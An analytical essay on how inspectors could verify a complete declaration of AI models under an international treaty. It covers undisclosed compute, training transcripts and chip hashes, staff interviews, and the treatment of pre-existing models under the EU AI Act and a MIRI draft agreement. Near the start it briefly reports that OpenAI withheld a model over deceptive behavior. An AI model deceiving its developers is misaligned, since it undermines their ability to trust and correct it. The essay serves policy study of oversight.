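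Astra is on sale, but later in September OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the firm wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). Cancelling a release does not delete the model, so if OpenAI still has the weights, its staff could use the model or train it further. A treaty that covered only released models would not require anyone to list it.

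The name GPT-6.1 Astra does not indicate how much computing the model took. It may have come from a new training run or from a little extra work on Astra. When Epoch AI considered the same question for updates to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, it allowed for anything from 1 to 100 per cent of the original's training compute. If that range also applies here, an inspector working from public information could not tell whether to look for a minor job or a second run as large as OpenAI's largest.

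In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and has not said when it will release it. The previous month, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI credited an internal model with solving a famous problem about the motion of fluids.

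OpenAI disclosed some computing figures with the manuscripts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This computing was used to run the model, so it would count as inference in the balance and gives no indication of how much the training took. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat OpenAI's claims about how the model solved the problems as unverified until others could use it.

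Outsiders know about the mathematics model because OpenAI chose to publish its work. Otherwise, they might have no sign that the model existed. Public counts of large models also depend on disclosure. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but it can count only models that their developers have announced and whose training compute it can estimate. A complete treaty list with that threshold could be considerably longer.

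### Models acquired without training

Even with perfect logs, the balance would miss any model that the laboratory downloaded, bought or stole. The largest GPT-3 model takes up 350 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in less than five minutes without using any AI chips. A model acquired this way would use a noticeable amount of computing only once the laboratory ran it for many users or tasks.

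Deriving one model from another uses computing, but often too little to notice. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced its o-series, models trained to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI presumed that they were built on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and estimated that the additional training used 1 to 30 per cent as much computing as the original training. It estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a reasoning model based on it would have added between 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Almost all of that range fits inside the 1 per cent gap in the example. Even the top of the range is less than half a per cent of the computing that OpenAI may have used for research and training in 2025.

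Imitation can also be cheap, because another firm has already paid for most of the work. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Denain and Wu mention the accusation but do not give a price. If each exchange had cost five cents, an invented figure, the collection would have cost $650,000. MiniMax also had to train on the material, but all its R&D computing, including work on its video generator Hailuo, cost $141 million over the year Denain and Wu examined. That is less than 3 per cent of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024.

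Claude produced its answers on machines that Anthropic was using. In a treaty balance, that computing would appear on Anthropic's side as ordinary service to customers, and MiniMax would have to account only for its own, much smaller share. If the two firms were in different countries, inspectors might find that both balances closed and still not learn that one model had been used to make the other.

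A country that follows the leaders may also need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor can learn which ideas are worth trying from publications, rumours or the behaviour of a finished model, and then put more of its computing into final training. The high share of computing that MiniMax put into final training fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and they consider three firms too few to draw a conclusion. If the explanation is right, an inspector could not assume that a laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's research budget had only a tenth of its ability to produce large models.

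### Computing that a state does not disclose

OpenAI would find it hard to hide a large data centre from inspectors. It rents its computing from companies that keep their own accounts, and it has to tell investors what it spends. Some of its sites are large enough for outsiders to study on satellite images. A state, by contrast, might own data centres that appear in no published accounts and pay for them from a secret budget.

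Global figures cannot rule out a large number of undisclosed chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 12 to 16 million were in operation. The other 4 to 8 million, at least twice OpenAI's total capacity, were probably in transit or awaiting installation. But Epoch AI did not trace these chips; it assumed a delay of three to six months between sale and use. It also estimates that the five best-equipped laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI computing. Smaller developers, cloud customers and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements used the rest.

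A patient state would not need a very large hidden site. In the example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so it would take about 290 days on 10,000. At the ratios of power to chips in OpenAI's figures, a site of that size would draw 11 to 19 megawatts, around 1 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The state would have to start early, because training that continued after the treaty took effect might expose the site to inspectors.

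To look for such sites, inspectors could start with chip manufacturers' sales records and try to trace each large shipment. These records would at least come from someone other than the state under inspection. They would be less useful if the state had bought its chips through smugglers, and useless for chips it had made itself.

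## Training records and staff testimony as proof of past training runs

Suppose a laboratory finished training a model in 2024 and a treaty takes effect in 2028. The laboratory has declared the model and must now convince inspectors that the declaration is accurate and omits no other training runs. It has since used its chips for other work, so its best evidence is the files it kept and what the people involved remember.

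*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how developers could keep training files that even a rival government would believe. Shavit designed the system for future runs, but it also shows what evidence is missing for runs that have already ended.

### Fingerprints, transcripts and reruns

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers spread its weights over many chips. Under the system, built-in software would briefly stop a chip at random moments (every ten days on average in Shavit's example) and copy the piece of the model it was holding. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it in memory that the developer cannot alter.

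For each run, the developer would also keep a training transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the settings needed to repeat the run, and the checkpoints saved during training.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching piece of the model and the transcript of the run it came from.

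Finally, inspectors would test the transcript. Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so they would repeat only a few segments. They would load one checkpoint, train it on the recorded data as far as the next checkpoint, and compare the result with the recorded weights:

error = distance between the rerun and the recorded checkpoint ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

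If the weights moved by 10 units between two checkpoints and the rerun ends 0.1 units from the second recorded checkpoint, the error is 1 per cent, which rounding differences between machines might explain. If the rerun ends 6 units away, the transcript does not describe how the developer got from one checkpoint to the next. To protect the developer's secrets, both sides would run this check on a small, isolated cluster that they both trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call that requirement "a tall order".

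For large runs, inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Shavit considers a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the owner of 100,000 H100s. Spread over a year, it would occupy at least 4,030 of them, or about 4 per cent. A chip that copies its memory every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a month. Each chip that inspectors pick therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of revealing the run, and 60 chips a year are enough:

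1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ = about 90 per cent

Inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year to have the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, could watch the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. He assumed a world stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s, and manufacturers had sold about two-thirds of that by the end of 2025.

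None of this works for the 2024 run, because its chips kept no such hashes. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. For an old run, inspectors would have to judge the transcript without any record from the chips.

### Did this data make this model?

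Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied how a developer could use a training transcript to convince an inspector that particular data had produced a given set of weights. They called this proof-of-training-data.

Their cheapest test uses a side effect of training. A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Just after training on a passage, the model predicts that passage slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The researchers defined it as:

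memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

If the loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on the passage, memorisation is 0.2. If the transcript places the passage between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, memorisation should jump at the tenth. An inspector can check this by running the checkpoints on a small sample of the data, without training anything. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in models with up to a billion. It was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker towards the end of training. With 1 per cent of the data, their new tests used about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, not counting any segments that inspectors decide to rerun.

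The second part of the protocol has to begin before training does. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot later substitute a more innocent-looking dataset and claim that it led to the same model. Developers cannot add this protection to a run that ended in 2024. Researchers have studied how developers might forge training proofs, and Choi and colleagues presented their tests as a first proposal, without a guarantee.

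Checking that a training transcript is complete poses the same problem, on a smaller scale, as checking that every model has been declared. Inspectors can test memorisation only of passages they know about, so the test won't reveal extra training material that a developer left out of the transcript. A rerun would expose the omission, but only if inspectors chose one of the affected segments.

The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance. This gap matters more now than in 2023, before reasoning models, because inspectors could verify the first and largest part of a reasoning model's training but not the part that taught it to reason.

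### Certificates written during training

More recent methods address some of these weaknesses, mostly by recording more during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that writes a certificate as the model trains. At every update, the program records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the declared data and code produce the recorded result. In the paper's tests, the program caught undeclared additions that the 2023 memorisation test missed, and it slowed training by at most 19 per cent.

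Repeating 1 per cent of the updates is enough to catch large changes but not small ones. The chance that the program repeats none of the updates containing undeclared data is 0.7 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰) if there are 500 of them, but 90 per cent if there are only ten. The largest model in the tests had 2 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as GPT-3. The fast version also relies on scrambled software that Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot reverse-engineer or imitate. This may be reasonable for the academic competitions in which they hope it will be used, but a government's hackers would have far more time and money to try.

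*SciCheck* (2026) uses a similar idea with less recording. The person training the model first commits to hashes of the checkpoints. A random draw then decides which segments someone else will rerun, and the person training the model keeps those segments and deletes the rest. This saves a great deal of storage, but an inspector who arrived four years later could not draw a new sample.

*OVIG* (2026) notes that inspectors who rerun a segment of training still need to allow for small differences, because two honest parties may get slightly different weights from the same segment if their machines add up numbers in a different order. Cryptographers have tried to avoid reruns by using mathematical proofs that a computation took place, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds such proofs substantially harder for training than for running a finished model. *Hardware-Level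 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes checking transcripts against chip logs, the core of Shavit's system, as needing research and development.

### From one run to every run

Even a perfect training transcript proves only that the laboratory trained the declared model in the declared way. Shavit encouraged companies to publish hashes of their transcripts voluntarily, but conceded that companies that did so could still have trained other models without disclosing them.

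Transcripts can help verify that a declaration is complete if inspectors have them for everything a cluster did. Inspectors could then verify the jobs in the cluster's logs rather than only add up their chip-hours. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this as a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a model above some threshold.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If inspectors have verified jobs that used 7.1 million of them, the remaining 100,000 could have done only about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, even at the chips' top speed. That is enough for an undeclared run of 10²³ FLOP on that cluster in that month, but not one of 10²⁴. Inspectors would also have to add up the remainders from different clusters and months, in case a developer had spread one run over several of them.

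The argument works only for clusters that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that auditors could look for undeclared work there, but it does not cover hidden clusters. Shavit's guarantee covers only the chips that the owner allows inspectors to monitor. He expected some chips to stay exempt at first, because the same chips are also used for work such as climate modelling.

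The argument also depends on having records from the beginning. If logging starts in 2028, inspectors may be able to rule out a large undeclared run on the monitored chips in 2029, but they learn nothing about runs in 2024. Perfect training transcripts of the models OpenAI released would explain less than a tenth of its estimated R&D computing costs for 2024. Explaining the rest would require records of its experiments and abandoned models.

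### Dating a digital file

Unlike South Africa's paper registers, a digital file has no ink to test, and its owner can set the date on it to anything.

Developers can protect a log by putting the hash of each entry into the next one, so that anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning records, explains that an intact chain shows that nobody altered the record after writing it, and an exact replay shows that someone can regenerate it. Neither shows that the record came from the training it is supposed to describe, so a developer could write the entire chain in 2028 and date it 2024.

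If a laboratory gave a hash of its logs to an outside auditor in 2024, or published the hash, inspectors in 2028 can confirm that the same logs existed in 2024. They still cannot be sure that the logs were accurate, but, like the South African operators of 1978, a laboratory that expected no inspection had less reason to falsify its records.

Without such a hash, inspectors would have to compare the files with records that other organisations made for their own purposes. Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rented and when. Electricity companies have meter readings, chip suppliers have delivery dates, and auditors have seen the bills. If a transcript describes a run on 20,000 rented chips in March 2024, but the provider billed the laboratory for only 8,000 that month, the transcript is wrong about the date or the number of chips. Inspectors could also search the files for anachronisms,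 such as a software library released after the supposed date.

Outside records are more useful for finding omissions than for confirming the transcript, because an invoice does not show what the customer's chips were doing. A laboratory that leaves a run out of its own files cannot remove the chip-hours from a supplier's accounts. If the supplier billed for 5 million chip-hours and the laboratory can produce records for only 3 million, inspectors know how much is missing and in which months to look. This works only if the supplier is independent and has kept its books. A government that owns the data centre, the power station and the chip factory could alter all the records together.

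### What developers keep

Developers have their own reasons to keep some, but not all, of their training records. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained those models. Such a description helps inspectors ask the right questions, but they cannot use it to rerun the training, as they could with a training transcript.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made this promise for reasons unrelated to treaties: some users are attached to old models, researchers want to study them, and the company thinks models might conceivably have interests of their own. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and it was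 the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The pledge would make Anthropic's initial declaration easier to check, since inspectors could hash and test a retired model instead of relying on the firm's description of it. The pledge usefully includes internal models, which outsiders may never have heard of. But it is voluntary, and it does not mention checkpoints, training data, logs or models that the firm trained but hardly used. Inspectors also could not recover a model's training history from its final weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in its training data.

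Anthropic also interviews each model about its development and use before retiring it, and keeps the answers. Inspectors should give these answers little weight, because a model has no reliable memory of its own training.

A full transcript would cost little to store compared with the price of a large run. Shavit expected that a single checkpoint might take up terabytes, and a hundred checkpoints of 2 terabytes each would fill 200 terabytes. The ban on deleting models between signature and inspection could therefore extend to transcripts and job logs. It would come too late for files that laboratories had already deleted, which may include records of some of the runs that inspectors most want to ask about.

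### What staff could reveal

If the records of a training run are gone, the people who worked on it may still remember it. A frontier run involves engineers who keep it going, researchers who prepare the data and test the checkpoints, and managers who decide which project gets the chips. The cloud provider's technicians might also have noticed that one customer occupied a whole building for three months, even if they didn't know why.

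Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both could start without new technology. Baker and colleagues are less certain. They think whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

Speaking up is risky. Baker and colleagues mention reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers, and employees of a secret state programme might face prison. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and rewards. As a precedent for rewards, it cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at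 Merrill Lynch received $83 million, a fifth of the bank's settlement. A treaty inspectorate that collected no fines would need another source of money for rewards. American securities law would also do little for an engineer who wanted to report an undeclared model in another country.

A government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which let staff talk without having to arrange a meeting. Former employees would also be worth interviewing, especially those who have moved abroad. In Iraq, for example, Hussein Kamel's flight to Jordan did more to get inspectors access to the archives than four years of requests.

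How well interviews work depends on how many people know about the hidden training run. In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom know about such a run. Inspectors interview 50 employees chosen at random, and each interviewee who knows has a one in four chance of giving the run away.

| People who know | Chance of discovery with 50 interviews | Chance with 1,000 interviews |
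|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| 5 | 6 per cent | 76 per cent |

The calculation overstates the inspectors' chances because it assumes that each person decides independently. Colleagues who share a manager, believe in the same cause or fear the same police may all stay silent. Wasil and colleagues list small organisations and strict secrecy among the ways to evade whistleblower schemes. A laboratory may also need fewer people for a secret run as AI systems do more of the work of training their successors.

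One credible witness can be enough to expose an omission. If an engineer names a run and the month it started, inspectors can ask the laboratory for its logs and the cloud provider for its invoices. Denials are much weaker evidence, since most employees know only about their own projects. Someone who worked on the declared model can truthfully say that she never heard of another one, even if a different team was training it at the time.

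## The EU AI Act and a draft superintelligence agreement: rules for models that already exist

A treaty would be easier to verify if it depended less on knowing every model that a party held on the first day. Drafters can reduce this dependence by grandfathering old models, which means exempting models that existed before the rules took effect from some or all of them. A party that may keep its old models gains less by leaving one off the list, but it has a reason to pass new models off as old ones. Inspectors therefore have to check how old a model is as well as whether it exists.

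### Bombs, battleships and buried shells

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts countries that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which it defines as nuclear-weapon states. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty commits the five to negotiate on disarmament but lets them keep their weapons in the meantime, while every other member promises never to acquire any. The five would hardly have joined a treaty that disarmed them at once, and the immediate aim was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

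The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no state could rush to qualify. A state also had to have exploded a nuclear device. Other countries can usually detect a nuclear test, so nobody had to search for hidden bombs to decide who qualified. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect that a training run has finished. The nearest equivalent to a test is publishing a model, because other people then hold dated copies of it.

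The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 exempted individual ships by naming the battleships and battlecruisers that each of five powers could keep, including 18 for the United States, 22 for the British Empire and 10 for Japan. These three had to dispose of the rest, even ships still under construction. The list let them stop an expensive building race without giving up the fleets they relied on. The list was also easy to check, since a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

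Even so, the powers argued over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Japan had commissioned in October 1921, less than three weeks before the conference opened. The United States proposed scrapping her as an unfinished ship, but Japan insisted on keeping her. In return, the United States could complete two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, though all three countries had to give up older ships.

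The treaty also limited what the powers could do to the ships they kept. They could add protection against aircraft and submarines, but only up to 3,000 tons per ship, and they could not change the side armour or the main guns, with some exceptions for France and Italy. Without such a limit, a navy could have rebuilt an old ship piece by piece into what was effectively a new one and kept the old ship's exemption.

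The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member choose not to declare or destroy chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977, if they stay buried, or that it dumped at sea before 1985. Recovering corroded shells from the seabed is dangerous and expensive, records of where they lie are often poor, and few would still work. Both cutoff dates fall years before the convention opened for signature in January 1993, so a state could not escape the rules by burying its current stockpile.

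That reasoning does not apply to AI models, because a stored copy does not corrode. A model that nobody has run for ten years will work as well as it did on the day its developer saved it, so drafters who want to exempt old models need other reasons.

### What the EU AI Act gives older models

The EU AI Act gives providers of older models extra time to comply instead of a permanent exemption. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025 for new models. Under Article 111, a provider that had put such a model on the EU market before then has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

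By the 2027 deadline, the provider must meet the same duties for the old model as for a new one. It must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", for which it sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Providers of those models must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

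In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission accepted that providers might be unable to do all of this for old models. They do not have to retrain a model to correct past actions if that is impossible. If information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, they may disclose and justify the gap. A regulator can accept such gaps because it mainly wants better documentation in future. Inspectors from a rival government would find the same explanation much harder to accept, because a party that was hiding something would also give it.

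The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, apparently without changing the deadline for older general-purpose models. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), describes changes to other parts of Article 111 but none to the deadline.

One of those changes concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or migration. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the rules apply, it may go on selling more units without meeting the rules until the design changes significantly. Because further units of software are copies, one early sale could exempt any number of later ones.

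For stand-alone systems, the amendment also moved the date on which the rules apply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This gives providers sixteen more months to make that first sale and keep a product outside the rules. The European Union blamed the postponement on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

Article 111 also contains a much shorter delay. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output as artificial, but those that put a system on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to start. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission and the member states had wanted six months and the European Parliament three. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes in its *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the delay does not extend to the Act's other transparency duties. Developers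 have little reason to rush a product out to gain four months on one duty, but an exemption that lasts until the next redesign could be worth a great deal to them.

The Act mostly does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. According to the Act's preamble, a model also counts as on the market if it is built into a product the developer sells. The duties do not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

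A model such as the one that wrote OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts might therefore never have to comply, whatever its age. This makes sense for a law that regulates a market, but a treaty that copied the rule would leave out the models that outsiders know least about.

### A draft agreement that freezes old models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to lead to human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades.

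The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site.

| Size of the run | First training of a new model | Any training of a model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
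| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Many models that already existed were trained with more compute than the main limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a later digest of the proposal, gives about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the earliest of them GPT-4.

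The draft lets people keep using all these models. Scher and colleagues thought it impossible to stop people from running them, because developers had published the weights of many. But they thought large modifications could be prevented, because those need many chips, which inspectors can find. Like the Washington treaty's rule on rebuilding, the draft lets owners keep what they have but not improve it much.

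Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. But that treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large ships to meet its limits, while the MIRI draft would not require anyone to delete a model.

Exempting models whose weights have been published makes sense. No government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and banning possession would make them all violators without making the model any less available. This argument doesn't apply to a model that exists only on its developer's machines. The developer could delete it or keep it under guard, and inspectors could at least watch this being done.

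For closed models, the argument depends on their capabilities. The draft aims to preserve access to existing AI services, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They concede that this could change. If using a model could cause a catastrophe or automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. They expect such controls to be more invasive, and checking how people use models to become harder, or even impossible, as models improve.

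That judgement is now more than a year old. By September 2026, OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. If the agreement had taken effect that month, this model would have qualified as old. The rule was cautious in 2025, but it becomes more permissive with every model that developers finish before it takes effect.

The exemption would also favour the countries that already lead, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. A state whose laboratories had already trained large models could keep them, while a state with none could never lawfully train its own above 10²⁴ FLOP. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it objected to this kind of unequal treatment. The inequality would be milder for AI, because any country can download an open-weight model and its citizens can pay to use many closed ones.

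### A register of chips but not of models

The MIRI draft does require an opening inventory of hardware. Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, each party must submit a register of all its chip clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and the party must update it at least every 90 days.

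Article VII provides for continuous on-site monitoring of how the parties use these chips. Operators may have to declare their workloads, and inspectors may rerun some of them to check the declarations. Article XIII lets the coalition's technical body test models, but only those that come from declared training under the agreement. Neither article requires a party to list the models it already has. This is consistent with the general approach MIRI describes, which relies mainly on controlling hardware because MIRI considers software much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

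In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe something closer to a list, as part of a hypothetical scenario leading up to the agreement. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their "high-consequence" AI systems. Other countries might volunteer the number of large models they had. Neither exchange would include the weights, and the scenario is not a recommendation.

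Without a list of existing models, inspectors would find it hard to apply the agreement's distinction between old and new models. Suppose a laboratory secretly trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP after the agreement took effect, and inspectors later found it running. The laboratory could claim it had trained the model before that date, and the inspectors would have no record from that date to disprove the claim.

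The limits also give laboratories a reason to lie in the other direction, by presenting an old model as a new one. A laboratory could not lawfully spend 5 × 10²³ FLOP on improving an old model, but it could ask to train a new model with that amount and improve the old one instead. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing, because they may examine the code and data before the run and ask for checkpoints during it. An early checkpoint of a new model should be almost useless, since training from scratch starts with random weights.

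### Four ways to treat old models

A treaty could exempt every model that existed before a certain date, or set the threshold for its rules above all existing models. It could instead exempt only the models whose hashes the parties submitted on the first day. It could also offer an amnesty that lets parties declare forgotten models late without punishment, though this would normally supplement a list rather than replace it.

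| Design | Rush to train before the deadline | New model passed off as old | Hidden old model | Repeated small upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption by date | Rewarded | Possible unless inspectors can prove its age | Little reason to hide one | Unlimited without a separate cap |
| Threshold above current models | Rewarded only up to the threshold | No benefit, because age does not matter | Outside the rules if below the threshold | Caught only if all training counts towards the total |
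| Closed list of hashes | Rewarded until the list closes | Prevented | Not detected | Any change ends the exemption |
| Amnesty for late declarations | Prolonged if late models become exempt | Made easier | More likely to come to light if hidden by mistake | Not affected |

### What a hash on the first day proves

Suppose a laboratory has three models, A, B and C, and on the first day it gives inspectors the hashes of A and B but not C. Two years later it shows them a file and says it is A. The inspectors compute the file's hash, and it matches the one on their list. They now know that this exact file existed by the day the laboratory submitted the hash, because nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

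Suppose they also find C. Its hash is not on the list, so the laboratory either trained C later or left it out, and they cannot tell which from the hash. If they never find C, they have two hashes that match two files, exactly as they would at an honest laboratory that had only ever had A and B.

If the treaty exempts only listed files, however, inspectors who find C do not have to work out how old it is, because the laboratory has no right to it whatever its age. This gives a party a strong reason to list every model it hopes to use openly. It deters a party that wants a secret reserve only if that party fears discovery.

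A party might also list too much. Hashing a file costs almost nothing, so a laboratory could lodge the hashes of thousands of checkpoints and decide later which of them to develop. The inspectors would know that all these files existed but not what they were. To prevent this, the treaty could require a description of each file and let inspectors test a random sample. If a laboratory had lodged 2,000 hashes and 5 per cent of the descriptions were false, a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one of these:

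1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = about 95 per cent

No sample from the list, however large, would reveal C.

### Rushing to beat the deadline

A blanket exemption with a future deadline gives developers a reason to train as much as they can before it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force 20 months after it opened for signature. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so it could complete about 21 in that time, all of them exempt. Drafters could avoid this by choosing a cut-off in the past, as the negotiators of the nuclear and chemical treaties did, but then a developer who has just finished a model would have a reason to claim that it was finished earlier. Outsiders with copies of a published model can disprove such a claim, but for an internal model inspectors would depend on training records and suppliers' invoices.

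Setting the threshold above all current models avoids arguments over how to treat older ones. McKernon and colleagues recommended this for their proposed national registry because existing models had not yet caused major harm and registering them retrospectively would burden developers. But Grok 3 exceeded their threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP five months after they published it, and treaties usually take longer than that to negotiate.

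To set a threshold above every existing model, the treaty's drafters would also have to know how much compute the largest one took, which they are supposed to learn from the initial declaration. Outsiders have no reliable figures for the closed models of 2026. A government that knew its own laboratories had passed the proposed threshold might argue for a higher one without explaining why, and other governments would then infer roughly what it was hiding.

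Most treaty proposals would set the threshold much lower. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in four of them. About 30 models that existed in 2025 were trained with more compute than even the highest of these, so the drafters would still have to decide what to do about those models.

A list of hashes could help, because the parties can submit it long before they agree on anything else. When negotiations begin, each government could deposit the hashes of its laboratories' models with a neutral body. Only files on that list would qualify as old under the resulting treaty. If the talks failed, each government would have revealed, at most, how many files it had hashed. Laboratories could still rush to finish models before the talks opened, but they would have less warning and would not know whether a treaty would follow.

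### Counting small upgrades

A laboratory that is allowed to keep an old model will want to maintain it, such as by correcting errors or training it on recent events. Each change may be harmless, but enough of them could turn the old model into a new one, and this would never be detected under a rule that covers only the latest change.

The "significant" change of design in the EU's rule for high-risk systems calls for a judgement, which a regulator can make about a company under its authority. Two rival governments would probably disagree about where the line lies, so a treaty needs a number. The 20 per cent rule that McKernon and colleagues proposed for new versions of a registered model shows how much depends on the starting point. If inspectors compare each version with the one before it, a developer can increase the training compute by 19 per cent four times without ever having to submit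 a full entry:

1.19 × 1.19 × 1.19 × 1.19 = about 2.0

The model would then have taken twice as much compute as the original. If inspectors compare each version with the last full entry, the developer has to submit a new full entry at the second step, when the increase reaches 42 per cent. McKernon and colleagues also want a model to go into a new family if it is deployed more than two years after its original family was first registered, because better algorithms could by then have made it much more capable at the same size.

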